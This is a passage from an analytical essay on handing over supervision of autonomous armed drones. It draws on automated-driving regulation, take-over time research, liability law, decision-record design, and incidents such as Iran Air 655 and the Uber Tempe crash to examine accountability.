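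1. The system recognizes that it will have to stop driving, for example because an exit is coming up, the weather is worsening or a sensor has failed. If it knew about the event in advance, it must ask early enough for the car to be able to stop first.
2. It alerts the driver and turns off any film or game on the car's built-in screen.
3. It keeps driving, and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds.
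4. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the system checks that they are attentive before it lets go.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down, turns on its hazard lights and stops. It may not begin this until at least 10 seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure.

The system also has to check beforehand that someone is available to take over. It issues a demand if the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second. It also looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, a demand. Nothing in the worked case suggests that the drones check whether anyone is at the supervisor's desk.

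The car's driver and the drone's supervisor each have 10 seconds to respond, but if they do nothing, the car begins to stop, whereas the drone attacks. An army that cites Regulation 157 to defend its 10-second veto would therefore be using the regulation's time limit without its safeguard.

Regulators have since moved away from a single number. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. These rules rely more on manufacturers' safety cases and on monitoring in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence published in December 2025, notes that the draft rules set no minimum transition period and left each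 manufacturer to justify its own.

### How long it takes to take over

Drivers of automated cars can put their hands back on the wheel quickly. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. With no emergency, the drivers took between about two and 26 seconds to take over.

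Understanding the situation takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting one to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between seven and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

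Drivers take even longer to steady the car. *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. Drivers did better when it switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

A quick response is poor evidence that a person has understood anything. Clicking "accept" within three seconds shows only that the supervisor is present and can operate the control.

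None of these times apply directly to a weapon. The volunteers were watching one stretch of road from one car, and they already knew how to drive. A supervisor may be following several drones and has to tell army trucks from civilian lorries. Three minutes would be plenty to regain control of a car, but it might not be enough to learn what normal traffic looks like on an unfamiliar road. An army could measure the time needed by having supervisors take over in a simulator that includes known civilian vehicles, and timing how long they take to identify as many of them as someone who has been on watch for an hour.

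### Liability under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law sets out who is liable at each stage of a control hand-over. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires that the person in the car be able to perceive a demand to take control (a "transition demand") and have enough time to prepare and do so. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), calls this person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who sits where they could drive while an approved self-driving feature is driving.

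A user-in-charge who is watching a film on the car's built-in screen when the car breaks the speed limit commits no speeding offence. If the car issues a transition demand, this immunity lasts until the transition period ends. After that, the user-in-charge is responsible for the driving even if they never touched the wheel. But the immunity still applies if the car then fails to meet its approval's requirement to deal safely with the lack of a response. It also covers a person who takes control just before a crash the car has already made inevitable, provided they then drive as carefully and competently as anyone could reasonably expect.

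A UK government statement to Parliament explains that legal responsibility for a car's driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, while the car drives itself. The company must keep the vehicle safe throughout its life and have enough money to pay penalties and redress, but it does not stand trial for speeding in the driver's place. If a self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer compensates the victims and may recover the money from whoever was at fault.

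Liability under this rule depends mainly on whether the feature was on and whether the time had run out. Nobody has to establish whether the user-in-charge understood the traffic when the period ended. The rule rests on the assumption that they had long enough, although the UK government was still asking in December 2025 how well drivers can resume control and what the minimum time should be. Its draft safety principles of June 2026 also leave these questions for later, according to its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), so no driver can rely on the immunity yet.

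Such a rule is valuable because drivers know what they are responsible for, and victims do not have to work out what someone was thinking. But it is fair only because officials must first be satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, and because a public register names the responsible company in advance. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, says that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

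An army could adopt an internal rule that a named officer answers for the drones whenever no supervisor has accepted the watch. If the army copied only the part that makes a person liable when the hand-over time runs out, the supervisor would take on the liability without the immunity. The rule also couldn't bind the International Criminal Court, which would still consider what each person knew and intended.

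### A hand-over for the road watch

The draft below applies these procedures to the 06:00 change of supervisor. Its times are only a starting point, and trial results should replace them.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 05:40 | The incoming supervisor sits beside the outgoing one and watches the same screen, with no duty to act |
| 05:50 | The outgoing supervisor gives the briefing |
| 05:57 | The incoming supervisor repeats the main points and vetoes a test nomination from their own login |
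| 06:00 | "I am ready to take the watch." "You have the watch." "I have the watch." |
| 06:00 to 06:20 | Both supervisors stay at the desk |
| 06:20 | The outgoing supervisor asks to leave, and the incoming one agrees or asks for more time |

The briefing should cover:

- the target profile, the area and the hours, with any changes since the incoming supervisor's last watch
- civilian traffic expected in the next few hours, and where that information comes from
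- every wrong nomination in the last watch, with pictures and the feature that gave it away
- open nominations, faulty drones and signs of jamming
- what each drone is currently set to do if it loses its link
- how to suspend all attacks, if the station allows it, and whom to call

The incoming supervisor should repeat the profile, the expected civilian traffic and the lost-link setting in their own words, since replying "understood" confirms only that they heard something. The two supervisors should spend the most time on wrong nominations. One in 40 nominations on this watch was wrong, and an incoming supervisor who has seen several recent examples has a better idea of what to look for.

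The incoming supervisor must refuse the watch if they are ill or exhausted, if the test veto fails, if nobody can say what the drones will do without a link, or if target nominations are arriving faster than one person can check them. The outgoing supervisor must refuse to leave if the incoming supervisor cannot repeat the main points. A refusal goes straight to the commander. It should count as a normal part of the procedure, because people who expect punishment for refusing will accept a watch even when they cannot supervise the drones.

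For the first 20 minutes, the incoming supervisor holds the watch and must check every nomination. The outgoing supervisor may also veto, but may not cancel the incoming supervisor's veto. Only one person at a time has the duty to check, because each might otherwise rely on the other to catch mistakes. If several nominations are open at once, either supervisor can call "split", and the station then assigns the nominations to them alternately.

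If nobody accepts the watch, it stays with the outgoing supervisor. If that person has collapsed or walked out, the drones keep observing but stop attacking, and they return to base if nobody takes over within a set time. This is equivalent to the car stopping at the roadside. An army using drones to watch a road can probably accept that some enemy vehicles will get through. A missile defence battery cannot stop firing as easily, so it may need a second supervisor already on duty.

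### What this would have changed at 06:04

Both supervisors would have been at the desk for the burst of 30 nominations, and together they could have made 24 full checks instead of about 12. If the lorry was equally likely to be any of the 30, its chance of a full check would have risen from 40 to 80 per cent. The outgoing supervisor would also have been familiar with the morning's traffic, unlike the newcomer.

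But six vehicles would still have gone without a full check. To protect them, the drones would have to hold each nomination until someone had examined it for 10 seconds, as already suggested for the whole watch. Two people following that rule would have cleared the queue about half a minute after the burst ended. The last vehicle would have waited less than half a minute longer than under the veto rule, and a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers less than 500 metres in that time. One person would have needed until about 06:08 to clear the queue.

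The extra time would have helped only if the screen showed more than the system's label.

If the outgoing supervisor knew that traffic picked up at six every morning, the briefing might have prompted the incoming one to ask to change the watch at 06:30 instead. The hand-over would also have established who held the watch at 06:04, assuming a reliable record of it survived. If the two supervisors exchanged no briefing and no words of acceptance at 06:00, the Navy's rule could leave the outgoing supervisor responsible even after leaving the post.

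### What a hand-over cannot transfer

A machine can check that it is fit to perform a task before taking it on. Under Regulation 157, a lane-keeping system may not switch on unless its self-check succeeds, its data recorder works and the driver is available. A drone could similarly confirm that it has received the right target profile. But a "control accepted" message shows only the state of the software, and nobody can demand an explanation from the drone later. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act passes responsibility not to the car but to a company, which can pay and can lose its authorisation. A hand-over of control to a weapon must therefore name a person as the recipient, normally the commander who accepted responsibility before deployment.

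Frequent hand-overs create new risks. If the army limited shifts to two hours to keep supervisors fresh, the twelve-hour watch would have six shifts. Each change takes 40 minutes, from 20 minutes before the hour to 20 minutes after it, so someone would be handing over for four of the twelve hours. Each briefing is also another chance to leave something out, and people who repeat the same words six times a day may stop listening to them.

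If drones handed the decision on every doubtful vehicle to their supervisor, they would do so most often when the road was crowded and the supervisor was busiest. A system should therefore alert the supervisor early and hold fire until the supervisor responds.

No hand-over is possible once the link is lost, because nobody can brief, accept or refuse. The drone can follow only the instructions already on board. After the Predator crash, the NTSB found that pilots did not know which route their drone would take first if it lost its link. One pilot had set the lost-link altitude at take-off and did not realize that it needed changing when the drone moved to a new area. The drone could not land by itself, so unless someone restored the link, it would circle until its fuel ran out.

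An unarmed drone is no longer dangerous once it has crashed, but the road drones would go on attacking after the link failed. The supervisor, who had formally accepted the watch, would still be at the desk but could no longer veto any attack. The procedure should state that responsibility for new attacks returns from the supervisor to the commander when the link fails, and that the supervisor's remaining duty is to report the lost link at once.

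## What time-stamped records can and cannot settle

If responsibility for new attacks returns to the commander when the link fails, someone has to know when it failed. A decision record, a time-stamped log of what the system and the people did, saw and acknowledged, can show this. It can also show who was on watch at 06:04 and whether a veto could have reached the drone. It is much weaker evidence of what the supervisor understood, or whether it was fair to expect them to catch the mistake.

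### What to record

An investigator of the lorry strike would want at least these fields:

| Field | What to store | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The exact version on each drone, and who approved it for use | Whether anyone had tested the software that made the mistake |
| Target profile | The profile, the closeness of match required, the area and the hours, with who approved them and when | Whether the profile was too broad |
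| Sensor data | The original images and readings behind each nomination | Whether the software misread them |
| Screen | A copy of the supervisor's display, including other open nominations | What the supervisor could have checked |
| Time available | When the nomination appeared on the screen and when the window closed | Whether the supervisor really had 10 seconds |
| Vetoes | Every press of the button, and when the drone received it | Whether an attack went ahead despite a veto |
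| Acknowledgements | Log-ins, hand-over statements and dismissed alarms | Who held the watch, and what they had confirmed |
| Link status | The signal at both ends, and the drone's lost-link setting | Whether anyone could have intervened |
| Result | What the drone reported, and what people later found on the ground | Whether the target was what the system took it for |

The veto window must be measured with times recorded at the supervisor's screen. If a nomination takes three seconds to travel from the drone, and the drone counts 10 seconds from its own decision, the supervisor has only seven seconds to veto it, even though the drone's log shows 10.

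The log should record an unused veto as "no input". If a programmer labels it "accepted" instead, someone reading the log months later will think the supervisor agreed to the attack.

### Clocks, tampering and custody

The drones and the control station have separate clocks, and ordinary clocks can drift by a second or more a day. If a drone's clock runs three seconds ahead of the station's, a veto that the supervisor sent after eight seconds appears in the combined log at 11 seconds, after the window closed. Many systems set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam along with the control link, so the times may be least reliable when they matter most. The unit can limit the problem by comparing every clock with a reference before and after the watch and logging the difference. Each device should also number its entries to preserve their order even if the times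 are wrong.

The software can make tampering visible by attaching to each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If someone alters the entry for 06:04, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a person who controls the whole log could alter the entry, then recalculate its hash and all the later ones. The station should therefore send its latest hash every minute to someone outside the unit, such as a military inspectorate. If anyone then rewrote an entry more than a minute old, the log would no longer match the hashes the inspectorate holds. The hashes reveal nothing about the drones or their targets.

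A chain of hashes cannot stop anyone from destroying the log, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. The inspectorate should also hold a full copy, because the unit that carried out the strike has a stake in what investigators find in the log.

### Car recorders and the "ethical black box"

UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to have a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It logs when the system switched on or off and why, each demand that the driver take over, each emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, and any collision it detects. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second, and the software version. Doherty (2021), a co-chair of the UN working group on these recorders, says in the presentation *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that the data should help establish a crash's cause and the status of the system and the driver.

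The recorder is better at showing who was in control than at explaining a crash, because the regulation does not require it to store what the car's sensors detected. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on these rules, reports that regulators agreed the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was driving. They accepted that others might also use the data to decide liability.

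UNECE's newer *DSSAD guidance document* adds sensor information and vehicle movements around events such as collisions to the recorded data. According to UNECE, regulators have since moved this guidance into the annexes of the new regulation on automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) summarizes technical advice that Britain commissioned on what the recorder should store for incident investigations.

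Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka addressed a different question, why a robot did what it did, in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. They thought this would make the cause of an accident much easier to find, but would not guarantee that investigators found it.

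In the lorry case, a car-style recorder would show that the link was up and who was logged in, while an ethical black box would help explain why the lorry was nominated as a target. Neither was designed to record what was on the supervisor's screen or the approval of the target profile, so a decision record for a weapon has to combine the two and add that information.

### Duties to keep records of weapons

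No treaty specifically requires an army to keep a decision record for an autonomous weapon. Two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require other records. One requires armies to record where they lay mines. The other, Protocol V on explosive remnants of war, requires them to record the explosive ordnance they use, as far as practicable, so that others can later clear whatever failed to explode. Protocol V could cover the road drones' munitions, but an army could comply by recording what it fired and where, without recording who decided to fire.

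Domestic rules don't fill this gap. The European Union's AI law requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The American directive on autonomous weapons applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including traceability, which calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Traceability therefore mainly concerns how engineers built the software. The directive does not specify what a weapon must log during an attack.

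The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) did not mention traceability, and some participants complained that language agreed earlier was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By July 2026 the draft required traceability and explainability, as the ICRC noted with approval in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the argument that followed. Pakistan's delegate said that without these qualities nobody could establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after a system had operated. Russia said it did not understand what the terms meant in practice, and the United States had "serious concerns". When Türkiye objected that the law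 on individual responsibility for such attacks was unsettled, the chair replied that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability.

In another United Nations transcript, Britain's delegate made the more technical objection that "traceable" generally means someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not that someone can trace a weapon to an accountable decision-maker. If that is right, even the July draft would have been more useful for explaining why the software chose the lorry than for showing who approved the profile or what the supervisor saw.

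Another United Nations transcript shows that the disputed terms were still in the text the day before adoption, with added explanations. Human Rights Watch confirms that the final version omitted them. The deletion left investigators without an agreed text to cite when an army says that its drones keep no useful log. It did not repeal a duty to keep decision records, because none existed.

An investigator can still argue that the duty to investigate requires records, since an army that keeps none cannot investigate properly. Pakistan regards that duty as established customary law when there are credible allegations of serious violations. The United States, however, objected that the draft's paragraph on internal investigations presented good practice as an obligation. A government that wants records now would do better to require them in its purchase contracts and rules of engagement than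 to wait for a treaty.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying some 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) had a nearly complete recording of what the ship's radar and computers had registered, which most inquiries lack. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them three days after the shootdown.

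The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile struck it at 13,500 feet. It answered identification queries only with a code of the type civilian aircraft use. Several members of the crew believed that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The officer who kept reporting a descent had a display in front of him that showed the altitude rising.

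The ship's written report that evening still described an F-14 at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also said at first that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. People on another American ship had seen it climbing, but without the tapes there would have been only the two crews' conflicting accounts.

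The tapes also helped explain some of the errors. An operator had attached a military identification code to the airliner. He had left his equipment pointed at the airport area for almost 90 seconds after the plane departed, so he may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. The figure of 7,800 feet was also in the data, but it was the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the water.

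Nobody could explain the false reports of a descent with the same confidence. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they expect. Investigators also thought the officer might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Crowe called the false reports the most puzzling mistake and said the investigation had not satisfactorily resolved it.

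The mistake's effect on the captain's decision is also uncertain. Crowe and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, read the same evidence and disagreed. Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have settled the decision, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The computers had not preserved what the captain and two other senior officers did at their consoles, and the investigators relied on witnesses' memories for what people had said over the ship's internal circuits.

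The report also corrects a common description of the case. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner. Crowe said the system was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft. It had collected accurate data that people might have used to work out that this was an airliner. This is a weaker claim than Kahn and colleagues make, but it better supports the case for recording the screen.

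The investigating officer recommended no discipline, but Crist sent a letter of censure to the captain's adviser on air defence, who had passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own display. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the secretary of defense agreed. The tapes showed where the plane was at every second, but the three senior officers still disagreed about whether anyone deserved even a private rebuke.

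### Tesla's last second

A record of who was in control can be accurate but misleading. In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Someone who checked only whether Autopilot was on at impact would find that the driver had control.

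A driver cannot do much in under a second, but these drivers seem to have had a chance to act earlier. Where NHTSA had video, the hazard would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Autopilot requires the driver to supervise it throughout, so the driver's duty began before it switched off.

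Most of the drivers had nevertheless passed the car's attention check, which relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave the driver no reminder until the final minute before the crash. The logs were therefore evidence against both the drivers, who had not reacted to something in plain view, and Tesla, whose check had accepted most of them as attentive.

A better counting rule reduces the problem. NHTSA requires companies to report qualifying crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds of impact. An army could similarly treat an attack as under the system's control if the supervisor had taken over too recently to understand the situation.

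The regulator found another weakness when it closed the investigation in 2024. A log that depends on a trigger misses any event that doesn't set it off, and Tesla mainly received data automatically from crashes in which a device such as an airbag had fired. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data:

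| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg, but did not classify her as a pedestrian then or later |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognized that a collision was imminent, and by design held back its reaction for a second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, took the wheel, which switched the automation off |

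By the most literal reading of the log, Vasquez was driving when the car hit Herzberg, but she had been in control for only a fiftieth of a second.

The NTSB still named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded its drivers.

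In a 2019 letter, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. The prosecutor also warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis of what Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, could have seen. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

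### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though the operator had only limited control. One of its cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, did not understand that it was stalling.

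Vasquez fits the idea only partly, since she probably could have prevented the death and was not doing her job. The idea should not excuse everyone who sits nearest the machine. The distribution of consequences fits better, because the NTSB found fault with both the driver and the company, but only the driver got a criminal record. There may be sound legal reasons for that, since a company's guilt is harder to prove, but they don't change the outcome for the driver.

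Hand-over records tend to create a moral crumple zone when they show in more detail that a supervisor accepted control than whether the supervisor could use it. The entry "watch accepted, 06:00:00" identifies the road supervisor and the exact second they accepted the watch. If no equally precise entry shows who chose the 10-second window or who allowed 30 nominations in two minutes, an investigator has only the supervisor's name and will be tempted to look no further.

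The danger grows if the log begins at the hand-over, because it then omits everything the designers and planners did beforehand. It also grows if the organization that would otherwise take the blame holds the remaining data and can choose what to release. The worst arrangement is a hand-over that takes effect automatically when time runs out, because the log can then show a transfer to someone who never knew about it.

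Records can also protect the operator. Without the data from Uber's car, nobody outside the company would have known that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and then failed to brake. An army that wants a fair log should record the supervisor's workload as well as the supervisor's name, and should also name everyone who approved the software, the profile and the time limit.

### The log from 06:00 to 06:05

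The log below shows how the worked case might look. The case does not give exact times, so the 30 nominations are assumed to arrive four seconds apart. The version numbers, match score and time of impact are also illustrative.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 06:00:00 | Outgoing supervisor logs off. Incoming supervisor logs on and accepts the watch |
| 06:00:01 | Software 4.2. Target profile 7, approved by the commander. Link up. Lost-link setting: continue attacking |
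| 06:03:00 | Nomination 1 on screen |
| 06:03:52 | Nomination 14 on screen: military vehicle, match 91 per cent. Nominations 12 and 13 still open |
| 06:04:02 | Nomination 14: no input. Attack proceeds |
| 06:04:09 | Nomination 14: military vehicle destroyed |
| 06:04:56 | Nomination 30 on screen |
| 06:05:00 | Link up. Nominations 29 and 30 still open |

Nomination 14 was the lorry. The log gives good answers to some questions and none to others:

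| Question | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the watch? | The incoming supervisor | Whether the outgoing one gave a briefing |
| Could a veto have reached the drone? | The link was up | Whether the button worked |
| How much time was there? | 10 seconds, shared at different moments with four other nominations | Whether the supervisor ever looked at this one |
| Did the supervisor agree to the attack? | No veto arrived | Whether they agreed, hesitated or never saw it |
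| Why did the software nominate the lorry? | It scored a 91 per cent match with profile 7 | Whether the profile was too broad or the software misread the image |
| What did the commander know? | The commander approved the profile | Whether the commander had seen the error rate |
| Who allowed 10 seconds and an unlimited number of nominations? | Nothing | The names, the reasons and any objections |
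| What did the drone destroy? | "Military vehicle" | That it was a civilian lorry |

An investigator who reads only the lines for nomination 14 sees a supervisor who had the full 10 seconds and did nothing. But the other 29 nominations show that nobody could have fully checked every vehicle. Anyone who extracts part of a log for a disciplinary file should therefore include several minutes on either side of the strike.

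The false description of the lorry is more troubling, because the drone logs each target as it classified it, and a mistaken attack therefore looks the same in the record as a successful one. Unless someone examines the wreck or the owner complains, the log for the day will show 196 attacks on military vehicles and no errors.

### Whether richer records would close the gap

Engineers may reply that most of the open questions in the table call for better logging. The station could record the supervisor's voice and eye movements, save every image on the screen, and attach the commander's test reports to the profile.

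With the original sensor data and the right software version, engineers could rerun the nomination and vary the image to see which features of the lorry caused the match. Investigators could also replay the two minutes to trained supervisors who do not know the outcome. If 18 out of 20 vetoed the attack on the lorry, it would be hard to argue that a competent person could not have caught the error. If only one did, the fault would lie with the arrangement. Such a replay would be a far better test of whether the supervisor was able to decide than an argument about hindsight.

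Eye tracking can show that the supervisor looked at the lorry for two seconds, but not that they recognized it. On the Vincennes, the officer's display showed the aircraft's correct altitude as it climbed, but he apparently reported that it was descending. A recording of his gaze might have shown whether he had looked at the number, but the investigators would still have had to explain why he misreported it.

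More data also cannot determine the standard people should be judged by. No sensor can measure whether hitting one civilian vehicle in every 40 attacks was an acceptable risk, or whether a reasonable officer would have put one person in charge of the whole screen. If everyone took proper care and harm still occurred, a perfect record would show that nobody was to blame, which would confirm the responsibility gap.

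Detailed monitoring may also change how supervisors behave. People who know that investigators will study everything they look at might veto more often to protect themselves, or open each image briefly so that the log shows they looked. Armies should use exercises to find out which of these happens. The risk is smaller if the log covers commanders and planners just as closely.

### Secrecy, lost drones and uncounted victims

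Armies have good reasons to keep these logs secret. An enemy could learn what to disguise from a target profile, and what jamming would achieve from the lost-link setting. The public version of the Vincennes report omits names, most of the rules of engagement and many entries in the timeline. States are also protecting their industries. Before the UN group adopted its report, Türkiye said that nothing in it should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

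Secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads a log, but the log should still be kept. An inspector with security clearance can read it in full and tell the lorry's owner the findings that matter, including whether the log was complete. The owner would still have to trust the inspector, so the inspector should not work under the commander whose decisions are in question.

Some records can be lost when the weapon is destroyed. While the link works, the control station keeps a copy of each nomination. Once jamming cuts the link, the only record of later attacks is on the drones. A drone that explodes on its target destroys that record, and the enemy may capture one that crashes. The December 2025 draft suggested self-destruct mechanisms as one way to keep control of these weapons, but these could also destroy the evidence. The drones could store encrypted copies of one another's logs and transmit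 them whenever the link returns. If an army cannot arrange that, the commander should know before launch that nobody will be able to reconstruct what the drones did while out of contact, as apparently happened in the reported Ukrainian test.

The most basic record-keeping failure is leaving out the victims. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, lists the British Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm among the concerns about Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. The ministry has acknowledged a single civilian death from its years of air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

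Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal showed how far official figures on civilian deaths can be from the truth in *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times investigation of the American-led air campaign in Iraq. They visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes and, in the areas they surveyed systematically, found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The coalition had published its own video of one strike in Mosul, labeled as the destruction of a car bomb factory. The video was authentic, but the building was a family home, and the label went uncorrected until a survivor challenged it.

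An army that uses autonomous weapons therefore needs people to check what the weapons hit. They can visit sites where that is safe, and otherwise study images and take reports from residents, hospitals and aid groups. The army should check a random sample of apparently successful attacks as well as those that lead to complaints. On the road, a random check of 20 of the day's 196 attacks would have had only about a one in ten chance of including the one that hit the lorry, so the army would also need a way for the lorry's owner to report the loss.
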